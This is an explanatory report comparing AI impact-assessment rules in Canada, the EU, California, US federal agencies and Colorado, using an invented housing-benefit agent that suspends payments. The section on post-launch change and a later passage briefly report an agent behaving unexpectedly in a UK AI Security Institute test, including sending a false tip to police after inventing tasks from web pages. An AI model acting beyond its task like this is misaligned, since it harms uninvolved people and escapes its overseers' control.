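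The 2025 questionnaire suits the benefits agent in some ways. It lists housing benefits as an example of social assistance, and it covers how long the effects of a decision last and how bad it would be to include someone wrongly. But it has no question about how often that happens, so the 15% error rate would appear only if the assessor mentioned it in a text box. It also has a yes-or-no question about whether clients can challenge a decision but no field for how long a challenge takes, so "yes" would be an accurate answer even if an appeal meant two months without payment.

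Scores from different versions of the questionnaire aren't comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one tool that sorts benefit claims show a raw score of 30 and Level I. The government's results for another such tool show a lower raw score, 27, but a higher level, Level II. The most likely explanation is that the two versions had different maximum scores.

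### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after its fourth review. The government's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the aims as more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The questionnaire now has more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more room to explain the answers.

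The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft it consulted on before amending the directive, is more specific. The table lists the draft's requirements, which may differ in places from the final wording.

| | Level I: little to no impact | Level II: moderate | Level III: high | Level IV: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | As Level I | The same notice, pointing to a published explanation of the system | As Level III |
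| Explanation | A published account of how the system works in general | Also an individual explanation for anyone denied a benefit or service, or subject to regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the system's output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
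| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The 2023 text was less strict at the lower levels. It required no notice at Level I and no approval to operate at Levels I and II, and it required a person to make the final decision only at Level III and above.

Some duties apply at every level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists testing and monitoring outcomes, consulting lawyers before development, and telling people how they can challenge a decision. The 2023 text required departments to provide only the recourse that already existed. The draft added that recourse must be "timely, effective, and easy to access". If the final text kept those words, a department would struggle to defend a two-month appeal during which a family has no housing benefit.

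The draft would also have required a senior official to approve the AIA and send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and effective. At least the approval step survived, since the current guidance has departments "review, approve and update" their assessments. The draft dropped the earlier duty to release government-owned source code, which made it less open in that respect.

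### A score that drops a level

In this invented example, the city's raw score is 98 points out of 169, or 58%, which would put the benefits agent at Level III. Its mitigation score is 64 out of 77, or 83%, so it qualifies for a 15% deduction from the raw score. The deduction lowers the raw score to 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which puts the agent at Level II.

Under the draft's requirements, the households would still receive an individual explanation. But no person would have to make the final decision, so the agent could suspend all 40 payments by itself, subject to quality checks and possible override. An assistant deputy minister could approve the system instead of the deputy head. The harm to a wrongly flagged household would be the same.

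The deduction is defensible if the safeguards prevent mistakes or correct them quickly. It also gives departments a reason to add safeguards beyond the minimum. Its effect is limited, since a system with the maximum raw score would keep 85% of that score and still be at Level IV.

However, the deduction is the same whichever safeguards earn it. Several mitigation questions are about audit trails, such as whether the records identify the version of the system behind each decision. Those records help an investigator later, but they don't help a tenant cover the rent. A department could also earn the deduction without any points for consultation, because it needs only 62 points and the other safeguards offer 67. So the city could avoid the requirement for a human decision partly because it keeps good records, without having consulted any tenants.

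The cut-off is also abrupt. With 61 mitigation points, the city would be just short of 80% and its score would return to 58%. This gives an assessor with 61 points an incentive to reconsider a doubtful answer. Reaching the cut-off matters more near the top of the scale, where a system with 149 of the 169 risk points, or 88%, could drop from Level IV to Level III and no longer need approval from ministers.

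The department first claims many of these points on the strength of promises. At the design stage, the Government of Canada's questionnaire asks whether there *will* be a process for logging overrides, testing for bias or hearing challenges. At the second assessment, it mostly asks whether that process exists. A department that has broken a promise should therefore lose the points for it before launch, if it answers honestly.

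By then, though, the team may have built the system around the lower level. Suppose the city designs the agent to suspend payments automatically because the first assessment put it at Level II, and then two of the promised safeguards run late. Just before launch, the second assessment puts the agent at Level III, and the city has to add a step in which an official decides each case. Changes are expensive at that stage, and everyone wants the system to go live.

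The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does prevent one kind of double counting. Carrying out the measures a level requires doesn't lower that level; only a new AIA can change it. A further fix would be to base the requirement for a human decision on the raw score. The city's safeguards could still reduce its paperwork, but a person would have to decide whether a family loses its housing benefit.

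### Assessments without a score

A questionnaire can establish that a department has a process for testing bias without specifying how good that process must be. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in parliamentary testimony recorded by openparliament.ca that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but "that wasn't developed".

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, has since explained how organisations, including companies and governments, can set up impact assessments for their AI systems. It covers when to do the assessments, who is responsible for them, who approves them and how they fit with other risk management. It also covers what to record about a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, its data and model, where it will operate, whom it may affect, and its possible benefits and harms.

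For the benefits agent, the most useful addition is probably foreseeable misuse. An assessor would have to consider, for instance, whether another department might treat a flag as proof of fraud. Canada's questionnaire covers attacks by malicious outsiders, but this kind of misreading by colleagues is a more ordinary danger.

The standard has no central scoring formula. Organisations set their own scales and thresholds for sensitive uses, so a city can adapt the assessment to housing benefit, but it can also set the thresholds so high that none of its AI systems would reach them. Because the standard is voluntary guidance, a poor result triggers no duties unless the organisation or a law has attached some.

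HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, is a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and a committee of its member states adopted the method in November 2024. It too is voluntary. It has four parts:

- A context-based risk analysis maps where and how the system will operate, and includes an early judgement on whether AI is a suitable solution at all.
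- A stakeholder engagement process brings in people whom the system may affect.
- A risk and impact assessment considers the scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood of each harm.
- A mitigation plan sets out how to prevent or reduce the harms, and how people can get a remedy.

HUDERIA is closer than Canada's tool to the human-rights tests of severity, because the assessor judges each harm separately instead of adding its score to points for data and software. For the benefits agent, a lost tenancy would stand out as grave and hard to reverse, even if the city kept a good audit trail. Consulting tenants could also reveal effects on landlords, whom the Canadian questionnaire tends to miss because most of its questions about people concern clients.

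Written judgements have no automatic consequences. In Canada, by contrast, a score of 51% means that a person makes the final decision. A city using HUDERIA could write a frank account of likely evictions, decide that the savings justify them, and let the agent carry on. Written judgements are also harder to compare across hundreds of systems. But Kaye warns that scores can mislead when people misread them or when the scores simplify a complicated legal idea such as discrimination.

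Neither method provides the standard that Casovan described as missing. An assessor could follow both exactly and still not know whether 15% wrong flags is too many for a system that stops people's housing benefit.

### When the system changes after launch

A system may change so much within a year that an earlier study no longer describes it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts part of this objection, writing that the risks are "difficult to fully anticipate during the development of a system". Departments therefore have to review, approve and update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. According to the guide on the directive's scope, a significant modification in practice calls for a new, updated AIA.

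These rules work well for changes the city decides to make. Giving the agent the power to reclaim past payments would change its functionality, and extending it to childcare benefit would change its scope. Replacing the agent's language model is harder to classify. The agent would have the same tools and job, but it might flag different households, and the department would have to judge whether that counts as a change in functionality or scope.

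Scheduled reviews have to catch everything else, such as an employer switching payroll software and sending its files in a new format. The directive sets no fixed interval for these reviews, but the guidance suggests holding them more often for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or sit at Level III or IV. If the benefits agent dropped to Level II, there would be one less reason to review it often.

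An agent can also behave unexpectedly when nothing about it has changed, as Claude did in some runs of the UK AI Security Institute's test. The rules on updating don't cover this variation, because no new version or purpose triggers a reassessment. Only monitoring or a check on the action itself can find it.

The directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, and the 2024 draft would have had them record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, then use those records to make corrections. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, goes further and calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, with nuclear power and aviation as models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These requirements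 seem excessive for many office tools, but less so for an agent that can stop thousands of people's income.

Monitoring of the benefits agent needs to be fast. If the city relied on successful appeals to detect a rise in the error rate, it would wait two months for the first results. At 40 a week, the agent would have proposed more than 300 further suspensions by then. The city could detect the rise much sooner by having a caseworker check a random sample of flags every week, and the assessment could state in advance the error rate at which the agent has to stop.

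## What European and American law requires, and whether it reaches single actions

Canada's directive binds only federal bodies. If the city with the benefits agent is in the EU, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because the agent handles personal data, and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) because the city is a public body using AI to decide who keeps a benefit. In the United States, California requires risk assessments from businesses, and a White House memorandum requires AI impact assessments from federal agencies. Neither rule would bind an American city, but both cover decisions much like suspending a housing benefit.

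All four rules call for system-level assessments. Their exact wording still matters because they differ in how they treat an agent's actions after launch that the assessment didn't describe.

### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the "controller" to complete an impact assessment before it starts any type of processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the benefits agent, that is the city, not the supplier.

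The article gives three examples: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases. The benefits agent evaluates households' finances and its flags cost them income, so the city would struggle to argue that it doesn't have to do an assessment. Having an official approve each suspension wouldn't change this, because Article 35, unlike the GDPR's separate rule on automated decisions, isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

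A DPIA must include at least a description of the processing and its purposes, a judgement on whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people whose data the city processes, and the measures to reduce those risks. The city must ask its data protection officer for advice and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned.

The judgement on necessity is the most useful of these for the 40 households, because the city would have to explain why it needs to stop payments based on a payroll match when it could write to people first. The risk assessment is too narrow, because it covers "data subjects", and a landlord is one only if the office holds data about that landlord. Article 35 does require the protective measures to take account of "other persons concerned", which gives a careful city a reason to include landlords anyway.

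The city doesn't have to publish the result. It has to consult the regulator before starting only if the assessment shows a high risk that the city can't reduce. The regulator then has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases. Otherwise the regulator sees the assessment only if it asks. A controller that skips the assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies, so in some countries the city would risk only an order to stop.

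### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a narrow class of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers fundamental rights in general, including data protection. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry one out for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, though not for critical infrastructure. Other private deployers must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to reject job applicants therefore does not have to carry out a FRIA, although recruitment is on the high-risk list.

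The duty clearly applies to the benefits agent. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city might claim an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare work for a person. But the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and judging a household's income from its records is very probably profiling.

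RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 27 as amended in 2026. The assessment has six parts, which the city might complete as follows:

- **(a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system.** The agent compares income records and flags households, an official approves the suspensions, and the payment system stops the money.
- **(b) The period and frequency of use.** Weekly, for two years.
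- **(c) The categories of people and groups likely to be affected.** Tenants on housing benefit, their children and their landlords.
- **(d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed.** Wrong flags, two months without the benefit, debt and eviction.
- **(e) How human oversight will work, following the instructions for use.** The name of the approving official's post, the evidence that official sees and the power to refuse.
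- **(f) What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.** The appeals procedure, and who can order the agent to stop.

The document could include the 15% error rate under part (d), because the Act requires providers to disclose how accurate a high-risk system is. Part (f) covers recourse but requires only a description of the complaint mechanism, so describing an appeal that takes two months would satisfy it.

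Article 27 wouldn't stop the city from deploying the agent even if the FRIA predicted 30 evictions a year, and that FRIA would still comply. The article sets no score or threshold, and doesn't require the city to consider alternatives.

The deployer must send its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Deployers using a system under an emergency authorisation, for example for public security, may be exempt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, lets equality bodies and other enforcers of fundamental rights obtain such documents through that authority when they need them for their work. The public has less access, but a public body must register its use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and the entry includes a summary of the FRIA's findings.

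### Reusing the data protection assessment

The two European assessments overlap, since both describe the system, its risks and the safeguards. The original Article 27, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, said the FRIA would "complement" an existing DPIA where the DPIA already met part of the duty. The amended article lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

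This saves the city from writing the same description twice, but the copied sections may cover too few people. If the DPIA covered only people whose data the office holds, a FRIA built on it could leave out landlords, even though part (c) covers anyone likely to be affected.

Some organisations have already combined the forms. DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* has a single project description, followed by separate checks on whether each assessment is necessary. The data protection part then covers necessity, the risks to people and the opinions of data subjects.

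The Commission's AI Office has to provide an official questionnaire for the FRIA, but so far it has published only a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft appeared on 16 November 2026 with an explanatory notice and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, and the Commission invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and will be able to fill it in online through the Commission's information platform. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out the key elements of a model template more than two years before the Commission's draft appeared.

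### A late start and an uncertain penalty

The FRIA was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

Deployers of systems already in use have longer to comply. If the city puts its agent into service before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030. An agent that proposes 40 suspensions a week would propose more than 5,500 in the 32 months between those dates. Most private deployers in the same position have no final deadline and must complete a FRIA only if the design changes significantly.

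The amendment's introductory text extends this grace period to other copies of the same product. A city that bought the agent in 2029 could therefore benefit if another customer had started using the same type and model in 2027. Whether a new language model counts as a significant change in design will matter a lot, because suppliers replace them every few months.

The penalty for skipping a FRIA is also uncertain, because it mostly depends on national law. The Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover apply to a list of breaches that includes deployers' general duties but not Article 27, which requires the FRIA. Member states must make their penalties "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but they can choose between fines, warnings and other measures, and decide how far to fine public bodies.

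The amendment creates one exception, for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office will supervise these systems and can fine the company for breaching any applicable part of the Act, including parts missing from the list. If the company used its own system in a way that required a FRIA and didn't do one, it could face the full fine. This wouldn't affect the city, which bought its agent from someone else.

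### California's weighing of risks against benefits

California's rules come from its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $26.6 million in yearly revenue. These businesses must carry out a risk assessment before they start any processing of personal information that presents a "significant risk" to consumers' privacy.

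Several activities require an assessment in California, including selling personal data and processing sensitive data. The one closest to the benefits case is using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a "significant decision", which means providing or denying someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. A large property company would have to do an assessment if its agent rejected rental applications by itself. It wouldn't have to do one on that ground if an employee understood the agent's output, analysed it along with other relevant information and had the authority to change the decision. California is more lenient here than Article 35 or the Canadian directive, which both cover systems that only support a human decision.

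The business must describe its purpose specifically; "to improve our services" isn't enough. It must also record the categories of data, the approximate number of consumers, the logic of the automated decision-making technology and its limitations, the benefits, the negative impacts and their causes, and the safeguards. It must then decide whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to the consumer, the business, other stakeholders and the public. Privacy has a broad meaning here, since the listed harms include discrimination and economic loss.

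An early draft would have banned any processing whose risks outweighed its benefits. The final rules describe restricting or prohibiting such processing only as the goal of the assessment, and leave the weighing to the business. The business's own savings count as a benefit, and the rules don't fix how much weight they get. If only euros counted, the city's 40 suspensions would pass easily, with up to €20,400 a month in correct savings against €3,600 withheld from people who were entitled to it. That comparison leaves out the harm to a family that can't pay the rent. A business could weigh the effects more carefully, but the rules wouldn't require it to.

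The regulator receives very little of the assessment. Businesses have until 1 April 2028 to submit a summary of their 2026 and 2027 assessments, giving the number of assessments, the activities they covered and the categories of data involved. For each later year in which they do assessments, the summary is due by the following 1 April. Businesses that were already processing data in a covered way when the rules took effect have until 31 December 2027 to assess that processing.

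An executive directly responsible for the assessments has to sign the submission under penalty of perjury, confirming that the business carried out the assessments and that the submitted information is true. The signature doesn't confirm that the weighing was sound, though an executive who faces a personal penalty will probably want to know that the documents exist. The regulator or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business has to produce within 30 days, but the public has no right to see them.

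The maximum fine is $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 for an intentional one. That is trivial for a large company if a missing assessment counts as one violation, but the total could be serious if the regulator counted each affected consumer separately.

### What US federal agencies have to do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 under the number M-25-21, governs how American federal agencies use AI. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts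 intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

A federal version of the benefits agent would almost certainly count as high-impact. Deciding whether people remain eligible for ongoing benefits and detecting fraudulent use of government services are both on the list of uses that count as high-impact unless an official argues otherwise in writing. The agency has to publish a summary of any decision that a listed use isn't high-impact.

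Agencies have to do seven things for each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an AI impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
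- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data and the model, and how using or not using AI could affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also includes a schedule for reassessment and an analysis of costs and savings. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

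This review is a strength, since none of the other documents requires a named person to look for gaps and pass the comments to the decision-maker. The section on effects is weaker because an agency has to record its own expected savings but could cover privacy and civil rights without estimating how much two months without a benefit would harm a household.

The memorandum also lets an agency run a pilot of limited scale and duration without the minimum practices if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. Forty households might well count as limited scale, but each would lose as much money as under the full system, and an agency is unlikely to let people opt out of a check for undeclared income.

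The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system after finding, in writing, that following them would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver needs a new certification every year. The agency has to report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification, unless law or government policy prevents publication.

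An agency that doesn't comply has to stop using the AI, but it isn't fined. The deadline for documenting compliance passed in April 2026. Members of the public can't enforce these requirements, because the memorandum creates no rights for them. They can read the agency's yearly list of AI uses and its summaries of waivers, but the agency doesn't have to publish the impact assessment.

### The five duties side by side

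The table compares these four duties and Canada's AIA with the main fields of a record for a single action.

| Field | DPIA (EU) | FRIA (EU) | Risk assessment (California) | AI impact assessment (US agencies) | AIA (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected groups | People whose data the controller processes | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Consumers, with an approximate number | The public in general | Mostly clients |
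| Severity | As part of "risk" | As part of "risk" | Negative impacts, weighed against benefits | Potential impacts, without a scale | Scored |
| Reversibility | No | No | No | No | Yes, on a four-step scale |
| Alternatives | Partly, through necessity | No | No | Partly: the existing process, or not using AI | Yes: a process without automation |
| Recourse | Only as a possible safeguard | Complaint mechanisms | Only as a possible safeguard | Separate duty to offer review and appeal | Yes-or-no question, plus a separate duty |
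| Publication | No | Summary, for public bodies | No | No | Yes |
| Independent check | Data protection officer's advice; regulator if high risk remains | Regulator receives it but need not review it | None required | Reviewer inside the agency | Expert review from Level II upwards |

Reversibility is the most surprising gap, because it is easy to record and often determines how much a mistake matters. Only Canada has assessors answer a direct question about it. A sensible assessor would mention it anyway when describing a risk, which the AI Act defines as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe. But a European city could list "loss of benefit" and "loss of tenancy" without noting that only the first is easy to reverse.

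The duties also differ in how easily an outsider could spot a bad assessment. A tenants' group could read Canada's published answers and dispute them. In Europe it could read a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and in California it would have to persuade the regulator to ask for the report.

### Whether one suspension triggers an assessment

None of the five duties requires an assessment just before an agent takes an ordinary action. The city would do a DPIA and a FRIA before launching the benefits agent, and both would cover this week's 40 suspensions along with all the others.

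The GDPR comes closest to reaching a single action because it defines "processing" as any operation or set of operations on personal data. Looking up one tenant's payroll record is processing, and so is marking one payment as suspended. But the Article 35 duty to assess impact applies to a *type* of processing, and one assessment can cover a set of similar operations that present similar high risks. The agent's suspensions are all the same type of processing, so one assessment can cover hundreds of them.

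The result changes if the agent does something new, such as searching tenants' social media for signs of a job when it can't find a payroll record. This is arguably a different type of processing with different risks, so the city would need a new DPIA, or at least a review of the old one, before the search. A single action could therefore breach Article 35. The agent would probably already have searched by the time anyone noticed. The regulator would then have grounds to act, but the rule would protect the tenant only if the city had built a check that stopped the agent from using sources the DPIA didn't cover.

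Article 27 applies less directly to single actions. As RGPD reproduces it, the duty applies to the "first use" of the system, and in "similar cases" the deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The article doesn't define similarity, so a supplier could offer one assessment to every city that buys its agent, even if one city decides appeals in five days and another in two months. That difference changes the severity of the harm, so a city that reuses somebody else's assessment should at least rewrite parts (d) and (f).

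After the first use, the city has to update the FRIA if it "considers" that one of the six parts has changed or is out of date. A new payroll format that doubled the number of wrong flags should require an update, because it changes the risks in part (d). One family's eviction hearing wouldn't require one, because the FRIA covers categories of people and already lists tenants at risk of eviction. The city makes this judgement itself, and it may not know about the new format.

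California's rules also let a business do one risk assessment for a "comparable set" of activities that present similar risks. The business must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. If a property company's AI agent started rejecting applicants for flats on a new ground, the company could lawfully take six weeks after the first such rejection to update its assessment.

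The American memorandum is the only one of the four whose trigger mentions "actions" as well as decisions. Its account of risk also covers AI applications that perform background tasks or silently decline to act, a description that fits many agents. However, the duty to assess applies to a "use case", such as checking whether people remain eligible for a benefit. The memorandum also encourages agencies to streamline approval for closely related use cases with similar risks, a step away from assessing each action separately.

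The term "principal basis" is hard to apply for a different reason. Under a footnote in the memorandum, AI can be part of a high-impact decision process without being high-impact itself if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency could say that its officials decide each suspension and treat the agent's flag as one lead among several. That argument is fair if the officials really check each household's file. But if an official approves 40 suspensions in ten minutes, the flag is the basis for all of them. The memorandum allows for this, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but somebody has to look at how the officials work as well as at the procedure manual.

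### An assistant with no fixed purpose

Law that depends on a system's purpose is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Suppose the same city gives its staff an office assistant with access to email and files. An official pastes in a tenant's records, asks whether the tenant still qualifies for housing benefit, and has the assistant send the answer to the payments team, which then stops the benefit.

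If the city did a DPIA for the assistant, it presumably covered only summaries and letters. Judging eligibility is a different type of processing with a higher risk, so Article 35 probably requires a separate assessment before anyone does it. The law is fairly clear on this, but the official is unlikely to think of typing a question into a chat window as starting a new processing operation.

The answer under the AI Act is much less clear. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider described in its instructions and marketing. The assistant's provider never offered it as a tool for judging benefit claims, so the assistant may not be high-risk, in which case no FRIA is required. However, a deployer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than a FRIA. It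 is doubtful that one official's question changes the purpose of the whole system, though regular use for judging claims across the office would be a stronger case.

A city in that position might get little help from the assistant's maker. Under the amended Act, the original provider normally has to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose assistants have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms.

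The American test works better here in principle because it depends on what the output did, not on what the provider intended. If a federal official stopped a benefit mainly because the assistant recommended doing so, the output was a principal basis for the decision. But the agency has to assess a use case before deploying it, and nobody there had planned this one. California's ADMT rules would not cover the decision if an employee properly analysed the assistant's answer and had authority to reject it, but forwarding it unread would not exempt the decision.

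The false tip to the Philadelphia police falls even further outside these laws. If a company in Europe had run the same test, the GDPR would have been hard to apply, because it protects identifiable living people and the message neither named nor described anyone. No deployer would have had to carry out a FRIA either, because inventing tasks on random web pages isn't on the high-risk list.

### Official guidance on agents

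In *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, Duball (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help providers and deployers determine whether their systems are high-risk. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists the role of intended purpose among the draft's general principles. The office assistant's status depends on how intended purpose is treated, so the final guidelines could settle much about how such assistants are classified.

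The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technical codes. Organisations that want to certify high-risk systems must use these codes to state which technologies they are competent to examine, and agents share a code with other emerging technologies. This may eventually improve the testing of agents before they go on sale, but it doesn't require anyone to assess what an agent is about to do. The American memorandum doesn't discuss agents separately, although its definition of AI covers systems that act with or without human oversight. The definition excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so an agency could use a fixed program to compare two income figures and stop payments without having to do an AI impact assessment.

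A city that wants action-level assessments can commit to them under the existing rules. It could use parts (e) and (f) of the FRIA, which cover human oversight and what happens when something goes wrong, to promise a written record for every proposed suspension and a call to the household before the payment stops. The market surveillance authority would then have that promise on file and could ask to see the records.

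## The case for notice and appeal instead of prior assessment

A law could require the city to call each household before stopping its payment, without requiring a written forecast as well. Supporters of notice and appeal prefer direct duties like this. They argue that forecasts are expensive and involve too much guesswork, and that someone who has just lost a benefit needs to know why and needs a person to review the decision.

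Much of their argument is that the people affected may know things the city doesn't. A wrongly flagged tenant may see at once that the payroll record comes from a job she left in the spring, and she can prove it with a letter from her old employer. The city would have to investigate all 40 households to find that out by itself.

Appeals also direct effort to the disputed cases. If only ten of the 40 households object, an official can spend an hour on each objection in the time it would take to spend 15 minutes on every household. This works well only if all six wrongly flagged households use their right to appeal.

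Notice and appeal also suit AI agents, because nobody has to predict an agent's steps. The tenant has the same right to an explanation no matter which records the agent consulted. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) similarly describes Colorado's new law as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

### How Colorado dropped its impact assessments

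Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in 2024, the first state law of its kind on the use of AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a post by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists the main duties. Developers and deployers had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which broadly means automated decisions that unfairly disadvantage particular groups. Deployers also had to set up risk-management programmes and conduct impact assessments, and the act required reports to the attorney general.

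Governor Jared Polis signed the act while expressing "reservations". Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025 and in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. The legislature postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). In March 2026 a policy work group proposed a replacement, which Polis strongly supported.

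The AI company xAI sued in April, arguing that parts of the 2024 act violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department then asked to join the case. Both objected particularly to the requirements on algorithmic discrimination, which is different from arguing that impact assessments are useless.

On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which removed the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reporting requirements. EPIC thought this might leave the court with little or nothing to decide. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the suit was still going in October and that enforcement was suspended. Federal pressure also continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a Trump administration proposal in July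 directed at state AI laws still named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado's reversal is poor evidence about whether assessments work. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 act as "never implemented", so Colorado never found out what its assessments would have cost or prevented.

### What the new act requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Its duties apply when automated decision-making technology "materially influences" such a decision.

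Most of the duties also depend on an "adverse outcome", a decision that "denies, terminates, revokes, or materially reduces or restricts" someone's access to an opportunity or service. Suspending a housing benefit would be one example. Offering someone materially worse prices or terms than similar people get also counts if those terms are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access.

The process has six parts:

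1. Before using the technology, the deployer gives a clear notice that it will play a part in decisions and explains how to find out more. A prominent public notice or a link is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a decision with an adverse outcome, the deployer describes in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It also explains the person's rights and offers a simple way to ask which product it used, who developed it and where the personal data came from.
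3. The person can ask how to obtain the personal data behind the decision and correct factual errors in it. The act doesn't require corrections to opinions, predictions or scores.
4. The person can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, has to consider the relevant evidence available, and may not simply default to the technology's output.
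5. The deployer keeps records that demonstrate its compliance for at least three years after the decision.
6. The attorney general alone enforces these duties. If a violation looks curable, the deployer gets a warning and 60 days to put it right before any legal action.

The attorney general can skip the 60-day cure period when a deployer has broken the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the cure provision expires in 2030. Enforcement may still be limited because the act gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that the extra work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week.

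Before a system is used, developers must still tell deployers in writing about its known limitations, its known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use it. The benefits agent's supplier would have to disclose a known problem with late payroll files, but the city wouldn't have to work out how that problem could affect its tenants.

The attorney general's office has to set the details by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require specific reasons for an adverse outcome. "Your income is above the program limit of $75,000" would be specific enough, but "internal policy" would not. If the decision relied on a score, the person would see the score. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who had no part in the original decision, and automated technology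 couldn't assist with the review. The deployer would have 45 days to complete the review and would have to keep a written justification of the result.

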